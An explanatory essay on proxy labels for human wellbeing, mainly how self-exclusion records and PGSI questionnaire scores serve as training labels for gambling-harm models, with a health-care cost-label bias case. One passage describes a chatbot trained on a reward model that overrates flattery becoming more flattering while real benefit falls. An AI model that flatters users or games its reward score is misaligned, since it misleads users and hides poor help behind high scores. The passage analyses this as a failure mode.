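# Proxy labels for human wellbeing and how they fail as training signals

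## What a proxy label is, and what gambling data can show about it

A proxy label is a recorded event or score that a model learns from in place of the thing its makers care about, which nobody measured. Proxy labels are common where the target is hard to observe, as human wellbeing is. A gambling company that wants to spot harm trains its model on customers who asked to be barred from gambling. A health system that wants to find its sickest patients trains on medical bills. A company that wants its chatbot to be good for people may train it on thumbs-up ratings. In each case the model learns to predict the record. Whether it also learns something about wellbeing depends on how closely the record follows wellbeing, which the training data alone cannot show.

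Online gambling operators record nearly everything their customers do on the site, and a handful of studies have compared those records with the same customers' answers to questionnaires about gambling problems.

### One gambler and her records

Ruth, an invented customer, plays slots on a licensed British site. The operator has the time and amount of every deposit and stake. It also knows that her bank declined two deposits in March, that she cancelled a withdrawal and played the money instead, and that she now plays after midnight on weekdays. In April she emails customer service to ask for a bonus. In June she asks the site to block her for six months, which the industry calls self-exclusion. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023) requires online licensees to watch for such behaviour using seven kinds of indicator: spend, patterns of spend, time spent gambling,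 gambling behaviour, contact from the customer, use of tools such as limits, and account indicators.

The operator does not know that Ruth owes £9,000 to a loan company, that she sleeps badly, or that her husband has found the bank statements and hardly speaks to her. Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* that operators cannot collect most of this information under current social norms. Two customers with identical records can therefore face very different risks. One person can easily afford a monthly loss that would use up another's rent money, and long hours on the site may be a hobby or a way of coping with distress.

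If the operator trains a model to predict who will self-exclude, Ruth's request in June is the proxy label. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the unobserved target and Y for the proxy that the model predicts instead. Its examples, from other fields, are cost of care as a proxy for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, and a supervisor's review for job performance.

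Measuring how far Y differs from Y* requires a reference measure, which is a better measurement of Y* that is harder to collect. In gambling this is usually a questionnaire such as the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). A reference measure also has errors. Ruth may understate her problems, particularly if the operator asks the questions, and her answers cover all her gambling, including on sites whose records this operator doesn't have.

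### Counting the errors

The base rate of a condition is the share of a population that has it. Ghaharian and colleagues cite estimates that 1.4% of adults worldwide meet the criteria for problem gambling, compared with roughly 16% of people who play online casino games or slots. Suppose Ruth's site has 10,000 customers and the 16% figure holds there. The other numbers below are made up.

| | Gambling problem | No gambling problem | Total |
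|---|---|---|---|
| Self-excluded | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Did not self-exclude | 1,300 | 8,200 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,600 | 8,400 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 300 of 500, or 60%. Recall is the share of people with the condition whom the label flags, here 300 of 1,600, or about 19%. Models also have precision and recall, and poor recall can persist long after a model is put into use. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside test of a widely deployed hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening illness. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

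Label noise is disagreement between the recorded label and the person's true state. Here the label is wrong about 200 people who excluded themselves without having a problem and 1,300 who had a problem and stayed, so 15% of the labels are wrong. A label that flagged nobody would be wrong about 16%, barely more. Ghaharian and colleagues make the same point about commercial risk models, whose vendors advertise accuracy of 80%, 87% or more than 90%. If one customer in ten has a problem, a model that flags no one is 90% accurate.

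The label's precision also depends on the base rate. If the same label were used in a population where 1.4% have a problem, and people with and without a problem self-excluded at the same rates as before, precision would drop from 60% to about 10%, because there would be far more people without a problem to flag by mistake.

Many gambling studies also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. Suppose two customers with a gambling problem score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without one score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a customer who has a problem with one who doesn't, and the customer with the problem scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is about 0.83. If the positive cases are customers who self-excluded, a model with that AUROC is good at ranking self-excluders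 above other customers, but its AUROC for gambling problems could be much lower.

A noisy label can still train a useful model. Let p be the chance that a customer with a given pattern of play has a gambling problem. If everyone with a problem self-excludes with the same probability c, and everyone without one does so with a smaller probability d, then this customer self-excludes with probability d + (c − d)p, which rises with p. A model with enough data would therefore rank customers correctly by their risk of a gambling problem, even if the label missed most people with a problem.

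This reassurance fails if there is a selection effect, meaning that the people who produce labels differ from those who do not. For example, people with a problem may self-exclude mainly once they run out of money. Then c is high for people whose deposits bounce and low for people who are losing heavily but still solvent, so a model trained on the label will score the second group too low. Training on more customers of the same kind will not correct this.

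### When the bill stood in for the illness

The standard demonstration of this comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had access, rare for outsiders, to a commercial algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted, and the medical records of the people it scored. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

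The hospital used the scores to select patients with complex needs for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score, with 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

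The algorithm did not use race as an input. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and its predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were. Since all the patients had insurance, Obermeyer and colleagues cite other explanations from earlier research, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

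The researchers tested how much the label mattered by training three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
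|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits, hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

In the first two columns, the models differ by a few percentage points, and a developer could defend any of them. But in the last column, one label puts nearly twice as many Black patients in the top group as another. Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments but corrected little of this. The patients enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

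The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and also found that, at equal scores, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients, with a total excess of 48,772. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process.

The paper's most quoted figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The best retrained model reached only 26.7%. The paper's reference measure, a count of diagnosed conditions, may understate the gap in illness, because people get diagnosed by seeing doctors and Black patients in the sample made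 fewer outpatient visits. Blood pressure and blood sugar readings also show a gap in the same direction.

Comparing the algorithm's score with a second measure of health, group by group, could have caught the problem, but someone has to have the second measure and think of using it. This comparison is fairly conventional, so *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* seems too pessimistic in holding that a conventional test of validity would have cleared cost as a label. The algorithm passed when tested against its own label, which helps explain why Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, call this mechanism harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

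A developer also can't count on richer data to correct the fault. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that an extra input can make a model worse when the label is a proxy. Its rule is to leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Visits to a gambling site's help pages might be such an input. Among customers who lose the same amount, those who read the help pages could be more likely to self-exclude but less likely to be in serious trouble. A model trained on self-exclusion would then mark them as high risk.

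### Predicting a label and rewarding it

So far the model has only predicted, and somebody else has acted on the score. Acting on a prediction changes what happens next. Liu and colleagues argue that developers should judge a deployed prediction system as an intervention, by its effects on decisions and outcomes, and they list systems that predicted acceptably but did little to help anyone. The action can also change the label. If the operator phones Ruth in April and she cuts down and doesn't self-exclude in June, her record looks like that of a customer who was never at risk.

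A reward model scores the outputs of an AI system, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that score well. Suppose that a reward model is meant to score how much an answer helps the user, but it overrates flattery. If one answer in a hundred is flattering, the scores are wrong for 1% of answers, and the model might still be a useful predictor. But if developers train a chatbot on those scores, flattery becomes more common, and the share of wrong scores rises above 1%. If this goes far enough, the score keeps rising while the real benefit stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

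A mistaken risk score can mean that Ruth doesn't get a phone call she needed, but it doesn't train her to play in ways the model misreads. If the operator instead set out to minimise self-exclusions, the easiest way would be to hide the self-exclusion button.

Most of the literature on proxy labels in institutions does not cover this case. Guerdan and colleagues exclude generative models and reinforcement learning (training by reward) from their framework, and Liu and colleagues limit theirs to decisions by institutions such as courts, hospitals and schools.

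### Why gambling, and where the likeness is weak

Gambling makes a good test partly because operators record behaviour in such detail. Gamblers' own estimates of their losses can be wrong by more than half, according to Delfabbro, Parke and Catania (2023) in *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*. An operator has the exact figure for its own site. Gambling also offers several labels to compare. Ghaharian and colleagues sort them into recorded events such as self-exclusion and account closure, screening questionnaires such as the PGSI, and single behavioural signs such as chasing losses. They decline to treat any one of these as the truth.

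Some studies link the records to the questionnaires, but only six of the 58 that Delfabbro and colleagues reviewed included an independent self-report measure of problem gambling. Much of the work uses data from a few operators, most of them European. The models are better at telling problem gamblers from people with no problem than at identifying moderate cases, where prevention would do the most good.

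The comparison between gambling and chatbots is weakest on money. The operator records a gambler's losses, and those losses are themselves part of the harm, so even a crude label based on spending captures some of the harm. A chatbot conversation leaves no such record. Two hours with a chatbot at one in the morning may cost the user nothing, and may be a comfort or a symptom of a problem. The nearest equivalent in gambling data is time on the site, one of the measures that Ghaharian and colleagues describe as ambiguous.

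Gambling labels also cover only harm. An operator can reasonably count a customer with no sign of trouble as a good result, but that standard is too low for a chatbot that is supposed to improve people's lives, because a user who never complains or leaves may still have gained nothing from it.

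## Using self-exclusion as the label

When Ruth asks her gambling site in June to block her, the site suspends her account for the period she chooses. Gamblers in British Columbia can choose from six months to three years. French sites offer one week to three years, according to *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* (2019), and provide no counselling during that time. When the period ends, the customer can log in and gamble again.

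Blocking one site leaves all the others open, so several countries have built national registers. Sweden's register, Spelpaus, opened in January 2019. According to Håkansson and Widinghoff's *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (2020), gamblers can register for one, three or six months, or indefinitely with the option to cancel after a year. Licensed operators check the register whenever someone tries to gamble, and turn away anyone on it. Britain's online equivalent, GAMSTOP, started in 2018 and became compulsory for licensed operators in 2020. *Rethinking self-exclusion and its role in gambling harm reduction*, by Greo Evidence Insights, reports that GAMSTOP now also offers a five-year exclusion that renews automatically unless the user opts out. Some exclusions will therefore remain in force because the user did not opt out of renewal.

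Meyer (2025) found in *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* that gamblers themselves made 96.8% of the country's 303,876 exclusion requests in 2024, although German law also allows relatives and operators to have a gambler excluded.

Researchers like self-exclusion because the operator already has a dated record of it for every customer, at no extra cost. Questionnaire data is harder to collect. When the betting site bwin hosted a short screening test for gambling problems, 2% of 100,000 subscribers completed it. Self-exclusion also looks more meaningful than a pattern of bets, because the customer has taken a deliberate step to stop.

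### Three models and three versions of the label

In *Predicting Online Gambling Self-Exclusion* (2016), Percy, Franca and colleagues used records from IGT, which supplies software to gambling sites. They began with 604 people who had self-excluded between April 2009 and July 2011. They dropped exclusions shorter than 180 days, which they regarded as cooling-off periods, and players without enough history to show a trend. They compared the remaining 176 self-excluders with 669 other regular players on 33 variables, such as whether stakes were rising. Their best model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it reached an AUROC of 0.79. It classified 80% of players correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would have been right about 79%. It identified only 21% of the self-excluders.

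The paper's headline results are much better, with 87% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94. The researchers got these results after balancing the two groups by adding 440 artificial self-excluders, which an algorithm generated from the real ones. They seem to have tested the model on this enlarged dataset. If so, it could score well by matching near-copies of players in its training data, and 0.79 is the safer figure. Two of the four authors worked for Bet Buddy, which sells software for spotting risky gambling. Percy was its lead researcher and Simo Dragicevic its founder.

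Finkenwirth, MacDonald and colleagues (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict self-exclusion status in online gamblers*, used a much larger sample from PlayNow.com, a gambling site owned by the province of British Columbia. The data covered online slots and table games from October 2014 to September 2015. After removing customers with fewer than 200 bets, they had 2,157 people with a record of self-exclusion and 17,526 without one. Their random forest used 20 variables describing how often, how much and how erratically people bet, and reached an AUROC of 0.75. When they balanced the groups by discarding customers without a record, rather than by adding synthetic self-excluders, the AUROC was similar, at 0.76.

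At the cut-off the researchers chose, the model found 69% of the self-excluders and correctly cleared 65% of everyone else. With these group sizes, it would flag about 7,600 people, of whom about 1,500 had a record of self-exclusion. That is one in five, compared with one in nine if customers were flagged at random.

In this dataset, "self-excluder" meant anyone with any record of self-exclusion. Some had excluded themselves years earlier and come back. Others did so during the year of data, which creates a different problem because a blocked customer cannot bet. The self-excluders gambled on 48 days of the year on average and the others on 59, and the block itself may explain some of that gap. Percy and colleagues had recognized this problem and removed totals such as days gambled from their inputs. With the totals left in, their models reached 95% to 98% accuracy, but for reasons that would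 be useless in practice. Finkenwirth and colleagues kept such totals, so their 0.75 may be somewhat too high. Their strongest signal, how much the amount bet varied from one session to the next, is less open to this objection.

The university centre that ran the study receives funding from the province and from the provincial lottery corporation, which supplied the data. The researchers say that neither had any further role in the analysis.

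Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*, avoided the problem by predicting exclusions that had not happened yet. They studied 25,720 customers of three European operators in six countries, who had all gambled on at least three days in December 2020. They used 30 days of each customer's play to predict who would self-exclude in January 2021. Only 414 (1.6%) did. The researchers trained their models on five countries at a time and tested them on the sixth. The best AUROC ranged from 0.67 in Spain to 0.79 in Austria. The paper's author affiliations include neccton, which sells player-tracking software.

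The variables that carried over between countries were the number of payment methods, changes to spending limits, earlier self-exclusions and the number of types of game played. Once the models had behavioural variables like these, the amounts staked, lost or deposited added nothing in five of the six countries. Hopfgartner and colleagues welcome this, because a model that doesn't rely on amounts of money can work for rich and poor customers alike. But we would also expect this result if the models had partly learned who uses safety tools. About 13% of the customers who had self-excluded in the previous 30 days did so again in January, compared with 1.5% of the rest.

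The share who self-excluded also ranged from 1.1% in Germany to 6.2% in Spain. Gambling problems may differ between the two countries, but so may how much operators advertise the tool, as the researchers acknowledge. They also counted exclusions as short as 24 hours, which Percy and colleagues would have discarded.

### Setting the label beside a questionnaire

None of these three studies asked the players whether they had a gambling problem. The largest comparison of self-exclusion with PGSI scores is PwC's *Remote Gambling Research* (2017), commissioned by GambleAware, a British charity funded by donations from the gambling industry. In April and May 2016, PwC surveyed active customers of Bet365, Ladbrokes, Sky Betting & Gaming and William Hill. The 10,635 people who replied were a small fraction of those invited. They answered the PGSI about their online gambling over the past year and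 reported whether they had ever self-excluded from an operator.

Later papers often repeat two figures from PwC's summary, which reports that 80% of "self-defined" problem gamblers had never self-excluded and that only 31% of past self-excluders "self-define" as problem gamblers. In the body of the report, a "self-defined" problem gambler is someone who scored 8 or more on the PGSI. The survey didn't ask people whether they considered themselves problem gamblers. The closest question was whether they had ever had concerns about their gambling, and 114 of the 675 people who scored 8 or more said they hadn't.

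The full breakdown is more informative than the two percentages.

| PGSI score | Respondents | Had ever self-excluded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no problem) | 3,947 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 1–2 (low risk) | 3,610 | 63 | 1.7% |
| 3–7 (moderate risk) | 2,403 | 222 | 9.2% |
| 8 or more (problem gambling) | 675 | 137 | 20.3% |
| All | 10,635 | 442 | 4.2% |

The 31% is 137 out of 442 self-excluders. Another 222, or half, scored between 3 and 7. Altogether 81% scored at least 3, compared with 29% of all respondents, and only 20 self-excluders scored zero. Self-exclusion is therefore a fairly good sign of at least some trouble with gambling, and its poor precision comes largely from the choice of cutoff score. A lower cutoff doesn't improve the other headline figure, though. Four in five people with the worst scores had never self-excluded, and in the moderate group it was nine in ten.

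PwC compared self-exclusion at any time with gambling problems in the past year. Someone who self-excluded in 2012, recovered and now bets a few pounds on football counts as a false alarm, even though the label may have been right at the time. PwC also surveyed only active customers, so it missed people who self-excluded and never came back.

Surveys that start from people in a self-exclusion programme give very different results. Finkenwirth and colleagues cite two of them to defend their label. McCormick, Cohen and Davies (2018) found that 74% of 269 people in British Columbia's programme scored as problem gamblers on the PGSI, and Hayer and Meyer (2011) found that 76% of 259 self-excluders from a European site met criteria for problem gambling. Two Swedish surveys were more like PwC's and asked a wider group whether they had ever used Spelpaus. Håkansson and Widinghoff surveyed regular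 online gamblers, while Håkansson and Henzel (2020) surveyed the general population in *Who chooses to enroll in a new national gambling self-exclusion system?*

| Survey | Starting point | Self-excluders | With problem gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayer and Meyer | Self-excluders from one site | 259 | 76% |
| McCormick and colleagues | People in a provincial programme | 269 | 74% |
| Håkansson and Widinghoff | Regular online gamblers | 65 | 40% |
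| PwC | Active customers of four operators | 442 | 31% |
| Håkansson and Henzel | General population web panel | 62 | 15% |

The bottom row is the weakest evidence. In that survey, 4% of respondents said they had used Spelpaus, but only about half a percent of Swedish adults were on the register at the time. Some respondents had probably misunderstood the question or clicked the wrong answer, and because self-exclusion is so rare, a few careless answers can outnumber the true ones. Of the 84 people who reported self-excluding, 22 have no PGSI score, a far higher share than among other respondents. The finding that 76% of self-excluders scored zero on the PGSI should therefore carry little weight.

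The gap between the top two rows and PwC's is harder to dismiss. Timing probably explains much of it, since people in a programme answer closer in time to whatever made them join. The figures in the top two rows may also be too high, because someone who opened an account, disliked the site and self-excluded the same evening has little reason to take part in research on self-exclusion.

If timing is the main explanation, the precision of the label depends on how a study defines it. Percy et al. and Hopfgartner et al. looked at play shortly before an exclusion, so the higher figures are more relevant to them, at least for the longer exclusions. Finkenwirth et al. cite the 74%, but their sample was active customers with an exclusion at any time on record, which is closer to the group PwC surveyed.

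### People who self-exclude after a day

*Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling* (Catania and Griffiths, 2021) tested the label without a questionnaire. The data came from Kindred, which ran the gambling site Unibet and employed Catania. The study covered 7,732 British customers who chose a six-month exclusion between January 2017 and May 2018. Of these, 19% had less than 24 hours of gambling activity beforehand, half had a week or less, and only 21% had more than 90 days.

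The researchers compared these customers with 141 others who had told customer service that they were addicted to gambling, after which Unibet closed their accounts permanently. The addicted group had spent an average of £2,584 each. The average was £201 for customers who self-excluded on the first day, £306 for the first week, £362 for the first month, £846 for the first three months and £593 for anyone who took longer. Catania and Griffiths reasoned that if self-exclusion were a good proxy for problem gambling, customers who self-excluded would have spent about as much as the addicted group. Since no group came near that amount, they concluded that self-exclusion is an unreliable proxy.

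The finding about timing is solid and matters a great deal for training models, but the spending comparison is much weaker. The figures are total amounts, so customers who left within a day had hardly any time to spend more, and £201 in a day is a far faster rate than £593 over three months or longer. The paper's discussion describes the first-day group as having no gambling activity, which cannot be true of all of them if their average was £201. The averages also depend on a few very heavy spenders. Among the 141, the standard deviation was £9,303, so their true average is uncertain by about £1,500 in either direction. The paper's two tables also give different customer counts for the periods.

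The people in the comparison group had also probably reached a late and expensive stage of addiction, since they had told a gambling company that they were addicted. A customer could have a serious gambling problem and still have spent much less at this one site than these people had.

### Reasons other than a gambling problem

Catania and Griffiths also cite earlier findings that point to other motives. In Hayer and Meyer's study, 26.3% of self-excluders excluded themselves because they were annoyed with the operator. Dragicevic and colleagues found that a quarter of self-excluders did so on the day they opened their account. Haeusler (2016), who used payment records from bwin to predict self-exclusion, found that 23.3% of customers who self-excluded in January 2015 had made no deposits in the previous year.

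Percy and colleagues also list boredom with gambling, curiosity about what would happen, and the hope of better treatment from the operator as reasons to self-exclude. In Sweden, Spelpaus also stops personalised gambling adverts by text message, email and post, and Håkansson and Henzel mention anecdotal reports of people who signed up for that reason alone.

These figures count against the label in different ways. An account with no deposits for a year is useless as a training example because it contains no recent play. A same-day exclusion gives a model very little to learn from, but it could be an impulse, a protest or a relapse cut short. Customers who are annoyed with the operator may also have a gambling problem, and losing a lot of money is a fairly common reason for annoyance. Hayer and Meyer's two percentages add up to more than 100, so if they describe the same group, at least a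 few of the annoyed customers were also problem gamblers.

Stated reasons may not be much of a guide. Finkenwirth and colleagues describe two attempts to use betting records alone to distinguish people who left a gambling site because of gambling problems from those who left for other reasons. Philander (2014) got an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55, and a 2018 study of online poker players by Luquiens and colleagues got 0.57 at best. The two groups bet in much the same way. Finkenwirth and colleagues suggest that many people who complain about the website may have a gambling problem they prefer not to mention. But the result would look the same if betting records contained little information about gambling problems among people who leave.

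A more recent Swedish interview study, *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* (2025), found that some people used Spelpaus to reassure a partner or relative, or to prove that they were willing to quit. In these cases, self-exclusion probably does indicate a gambling problem, but its date depends on when somebody else found out. If Ruth's husband had opened the bank statements in February, she would have been labelled four months sooner, with no change in how she gambled.

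### How far the defence holds

One argument for the label is that self-exclusion is associated with gambling problems. In PwC's table, people who scored 8 or more were 40 times as likely to have self-excluded as people who scored zero. Although the label has low recall, a model trained on it can still rank people well if everyone with a problem is equally likely to self-exclude.

That condition doesn't seem to hold. *Qualitative Experience of Self-Exclusion Programs* (2023), a review of interview studies, reports that gamblers have to recognise their problem before they self-exclude, and that many don't realise how serious it is. Self-exclusion also seems to depend on the type of game. Among Håkansson and Widinghoff's regular online gamblers, those who had played online casino games in the past year had eight times the odds of having self-excluded, after adjusting for gambling problems, age,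 sex and other kinds of gambling. For sports bettors, the odds were less than half those of other gamblers. These estimates are rough because the sample included only 65 self-excluders. The adjustment also recorded gambling problems only as present or absent, so it may have missed more serious problems among casino players. Still, a model trained on such data would probably rate a sports bettor as safer than a casino player with an equally serious problem.

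Defenders can also argue that people who self-exclude early are often in trouble on another site. This is plausible, since PwC found that most problem gamblers used several sites, but even a correct label doesn't make such an example much use for training. Suppose Ruth, shut out of her usual site, opens an account with a competitor, loses £200 in an evening and blocks herself there as well. The competitor's label is correct, but its record of her covers only one evening and looks like that of any new customer having a bad night. A model trained on many such cases will learn to flag new customers.

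Other people may self-exclude to protect themselves after earlier harm. Håkansson and Henzel's survey provides some support for this. Among respondents with a PGSI score of 2 or less, those who had self-excluded were more likely to report recurrent trouble paying their bills in the past year. Debts can outlast the gambling that caused them, but they have many other causes, and the doubts about who had really used Spelpaus apply here too. If the explanation is right, the label marks a history of harm. That could be worth knowing, but this month's bets are the wrong data for detecting it.

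The most practical suggestion is to keep only established players, and all three prediction studies did so to some degree. Finkenwirth and colleagues required 200 bets, which by their own estimate could take less than half an hour on a slot machine. When they required ten sessions instead, the AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.73. Percy and colleagues were much stricter and kept fewer than a third of their self-excluders. Filtering is worth doing because it removes the empty accounts, but nobody in these studies used a questionnaire to check whether the people who remain are more likely to have a gambling problem. Catania and Griffiths's figures give reason for doubt, since customers who self-excluded after more than three months had still spent less than a quarter as much as the addicted group. The filter also leaves the model with no examples of people who get into trouble in their first week.

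Keeping only long exclusions is a similar idea with even less evidence for it. In Håkansson and Widinghoff's survey, people who had chosen the longest period were no more likely than other self-excluders to have gambling problems, although only 17 people had chosen it.

Operators sometimes treat self-exclusion as sufficient evidence of problem gambling despite these doubts. To test its model, PwC asked the four companies for data on customers whom their staff had investigated and confirmed as problem gamblers. Two sent data, but one had identified its problem gamblers by self-exclusion alone, and PwC left that company's data out of the test.

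Hopfgartner and colleagues call the use of self-exclusion as a proxy controversial. They propose a more modest use for their model, which is to find high-risk customers and tell them that self-exclusion exists. For this purpose, it matters less whether self-exclusion is a good measure of harm. But such a model most confidently identifies customers who already change their limits and have self-excluded before, and these customers are the least likely to need this information.

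## Using screening scores as the label

Most people with a gambling problem never self-exclude, so a label that covers them must come from another source. This is usually the PGSI, the questionnaire that PwC compared with self-exclusion. Several research teams have trained models to predict PGSI scores from customers' betting records.

### Nine questions and a cutoff

The PGSI has nine questions about how often something has happened in the past 12 months. Each answer scores 0 for "never", 1 for "sometimes", 2 for "most of the time" and 3 for "almost always", so the total runs from 0 to 27. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) divides the questions into four about behaviour and five about consequences. The last column below gives Ruth's answers.

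| In the past year, how often has the person... | Kind | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| bet more than they could afford to lose | Behaviour | 2 |
| needed larger bets for the same excitement | Behaviour | 0 |
| gone back to win back losses | Behaviour | 2 |
| borrowed or sold something to gamble | Behaviour | 1 |
| felt they might have a gambling problem | Consequence | 1 |
| had health problems from gambling, including stress | Consequence | 1 |
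| heard criticism of their gambling | Consequence | 1 |
| had money problems because of gambling | Consequence | 2 |
| felt guilty about gambling | Consequence | 1 |

Ruth scores 11, above the standard threshold of 8 for problem gambling. Some researchers use 5 as their cutoff and call everyone above it "at risk".

*Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Murch, French and Kairouz, 2025) describes the PGSI as a hybrid of problem behaviours, signs of addiction and effects on health. The PGSI adds these together, so very different people can get the same total. Someone who answers "sometimes" to eight questions scores 8. Someone who almost always chases losses and needs bigger bets, and who bets too much most of the time, also scores 8 without reporting any bad consequences. With a cutoff of 8, both get the same label as a person who scores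 the maximum of 27.

The PGSI does not measure wellbeing as a whole. It has no questions about whether Ruth has friends or likes her life, and its questions about health and money cover only the problems she blames on gambling. A person can score zero and be miserable for other reasons. The score also depends on what she notices and is willing to admit. If Ruth blamed her bad sleep on work, and changed that answer and three others from "sometimes" to "never", she would score 7. A cutoff of 8 would then label her as a customer without a gambling problem, and the model would learn from that label.

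### Agreement with other measures

People's answers to the PGSI's nine questions are closely correlated. *Gambling in the Shadow of War*, a survey that used the PGSI several times, reports a Cronbach's alpha above 0.91 each time. This statistic has a maximum of 1 and rises as the answers to different questions become more correlated. It measures consistency rather than accuracy, so someone who clicks "almost always" nine times without reading the questions raises it.

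An Australian survey, *Affected Other Prevalence and Profiles*, cites the PGSI's original 2001 validation, in which the PGSI identified between 62% and 83% of the people whom other measures classified as problem gamblers, with almost no false alarms. The survey calls this sensitivity excellent, but that overstates the lower figure, at which the PGSI missed 38% of these people.

The PGSI is not meant to diagnose gambling disorder, which the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, defines as meeting at least four of nine criteria. Perrot, Hardouin and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a prediction model for online gambling problems*, count this as an advantage because the score also covers milder problems that fall short of a disorder.

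*Assessing Gambling Disorder Using Semistructured Interviews or Self Report* compared a clinical interview with a self-report questionnaire on the DSM-5 criteria, using 204 Swedish gamblers, some from treatment and self-help groups. On the questionnaire, 71% qualified for the diagnosis, compared with 54% in the interview. Agreement between the two ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 on the kappa scale, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The questionnaire was not the PGSI, but the result is a reason for caution about any self-report label, because the same people were assessed for the same disorder both times. It is unclear which method was right, since an interviewer can find out what a person means by "preoccupied", but some people may admit less to an interviewer than on a form.

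### Models trained on PGSI scores

The linked studies all have the same basic design. Customers fill in the PGSI, and researchers match the answers to each customer's account records, then train a model to predict from the records who scored above the cutoff.

Perrot and colleagues had the broadest data on online gambling, because the French regulator supplied records from every licensed poker, sports-betting and horse-racing site. They also used lottery records from the national operator. For each PGSI item that a respondent had experienced in the past year, the researchers asked again about the past 30 days, and they trained their models on the 30-day score.

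Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, used data from a North American site offering lottery, casino, bingo and sports betting. After data cleaning, 1,611 respondents remained, of whom 648 had played only the lottery in the previous 30 days. Only 6.3% of these lottery-only players scored 8 or more. They excluded the whole group, reasoning that a model would otherwise learn little except that lottery players are safe. This left 963 people, including 168 who scored 8 or more. They trained five kinds of model on 80% of this sample and tested them on the rest.

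*Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* (Heirene, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites. The table also includes two earlier studies. Luquiens and colleagues (2016) studied French poker players, and Murch and colleagues (2023) studied customers of Loto-Québec, the provincial gambling company.

| Study | Customers | PGSI cutoff | Records used | AUROC |
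|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luquiens, 2016 | 14,261 poker players | 5 | 30 days | 0.73 |
| Perrot and colleagues | 7,359 poker players and sports and horse-race bettors | 8 | 4 months | 0.82 |
| | Same | 5 | 4 months | 0.80 |
| | 5,079 lottery players | 8 | 4 months | 0.76 |
| Auer and Griffiths, 2022 | 945 casino players | 8 | 30 days | 0.73 |
| Murch, 2023 | 9,145 customers, all games | 8 | 12 months | 0.83 |
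| | Same | 5 | 12 months | 0.84 |
| Heirene and colleagues | 1,470 sports and race bettors | 8 | 30 days | 0.74–0.75 |
| Auer and Griffiths, 2026 | 963 casino, bingo and sports customers | 8 | 30 days | 0.79 |

These figures are a little higher than the AUROCs for self-exclusion, which ranged from 0.67 to 0.79. That doesn't make the PGSI a better label, because each model's AUROC measures only how well it predicts the label it was trained to predict.

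The differences between the studies are also hard to interpret. Perrot and colleagues credit their result to having records from many operators, but matching a 30-day score to recent play may have helped too. Auer and Griffiths suspect that the Quebec study had an easier task because it included people who had barely gambled in recent weeks. Their own 0.79 is imprecise. Their published error rates imply that only about 30 people in the test set scored 8 or more, which gives a margin of error of around ±0.1. The estimate for Perrot's lottery model is even less precise, with 11 problem gamblers in the test set and a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.93.

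In most of these studies, the label covers a year but the records cover only a month. A customer who had serious gambling problems in the autumn but now bets £5 on Saturdays may still score above 8 in the spring, and the model will learn to treat £5 Saturday bets as a sign of problem gambling. Longer records may not solve this, since Heirene and colleagues got much the same AUROC from six months of data as from 30 days.

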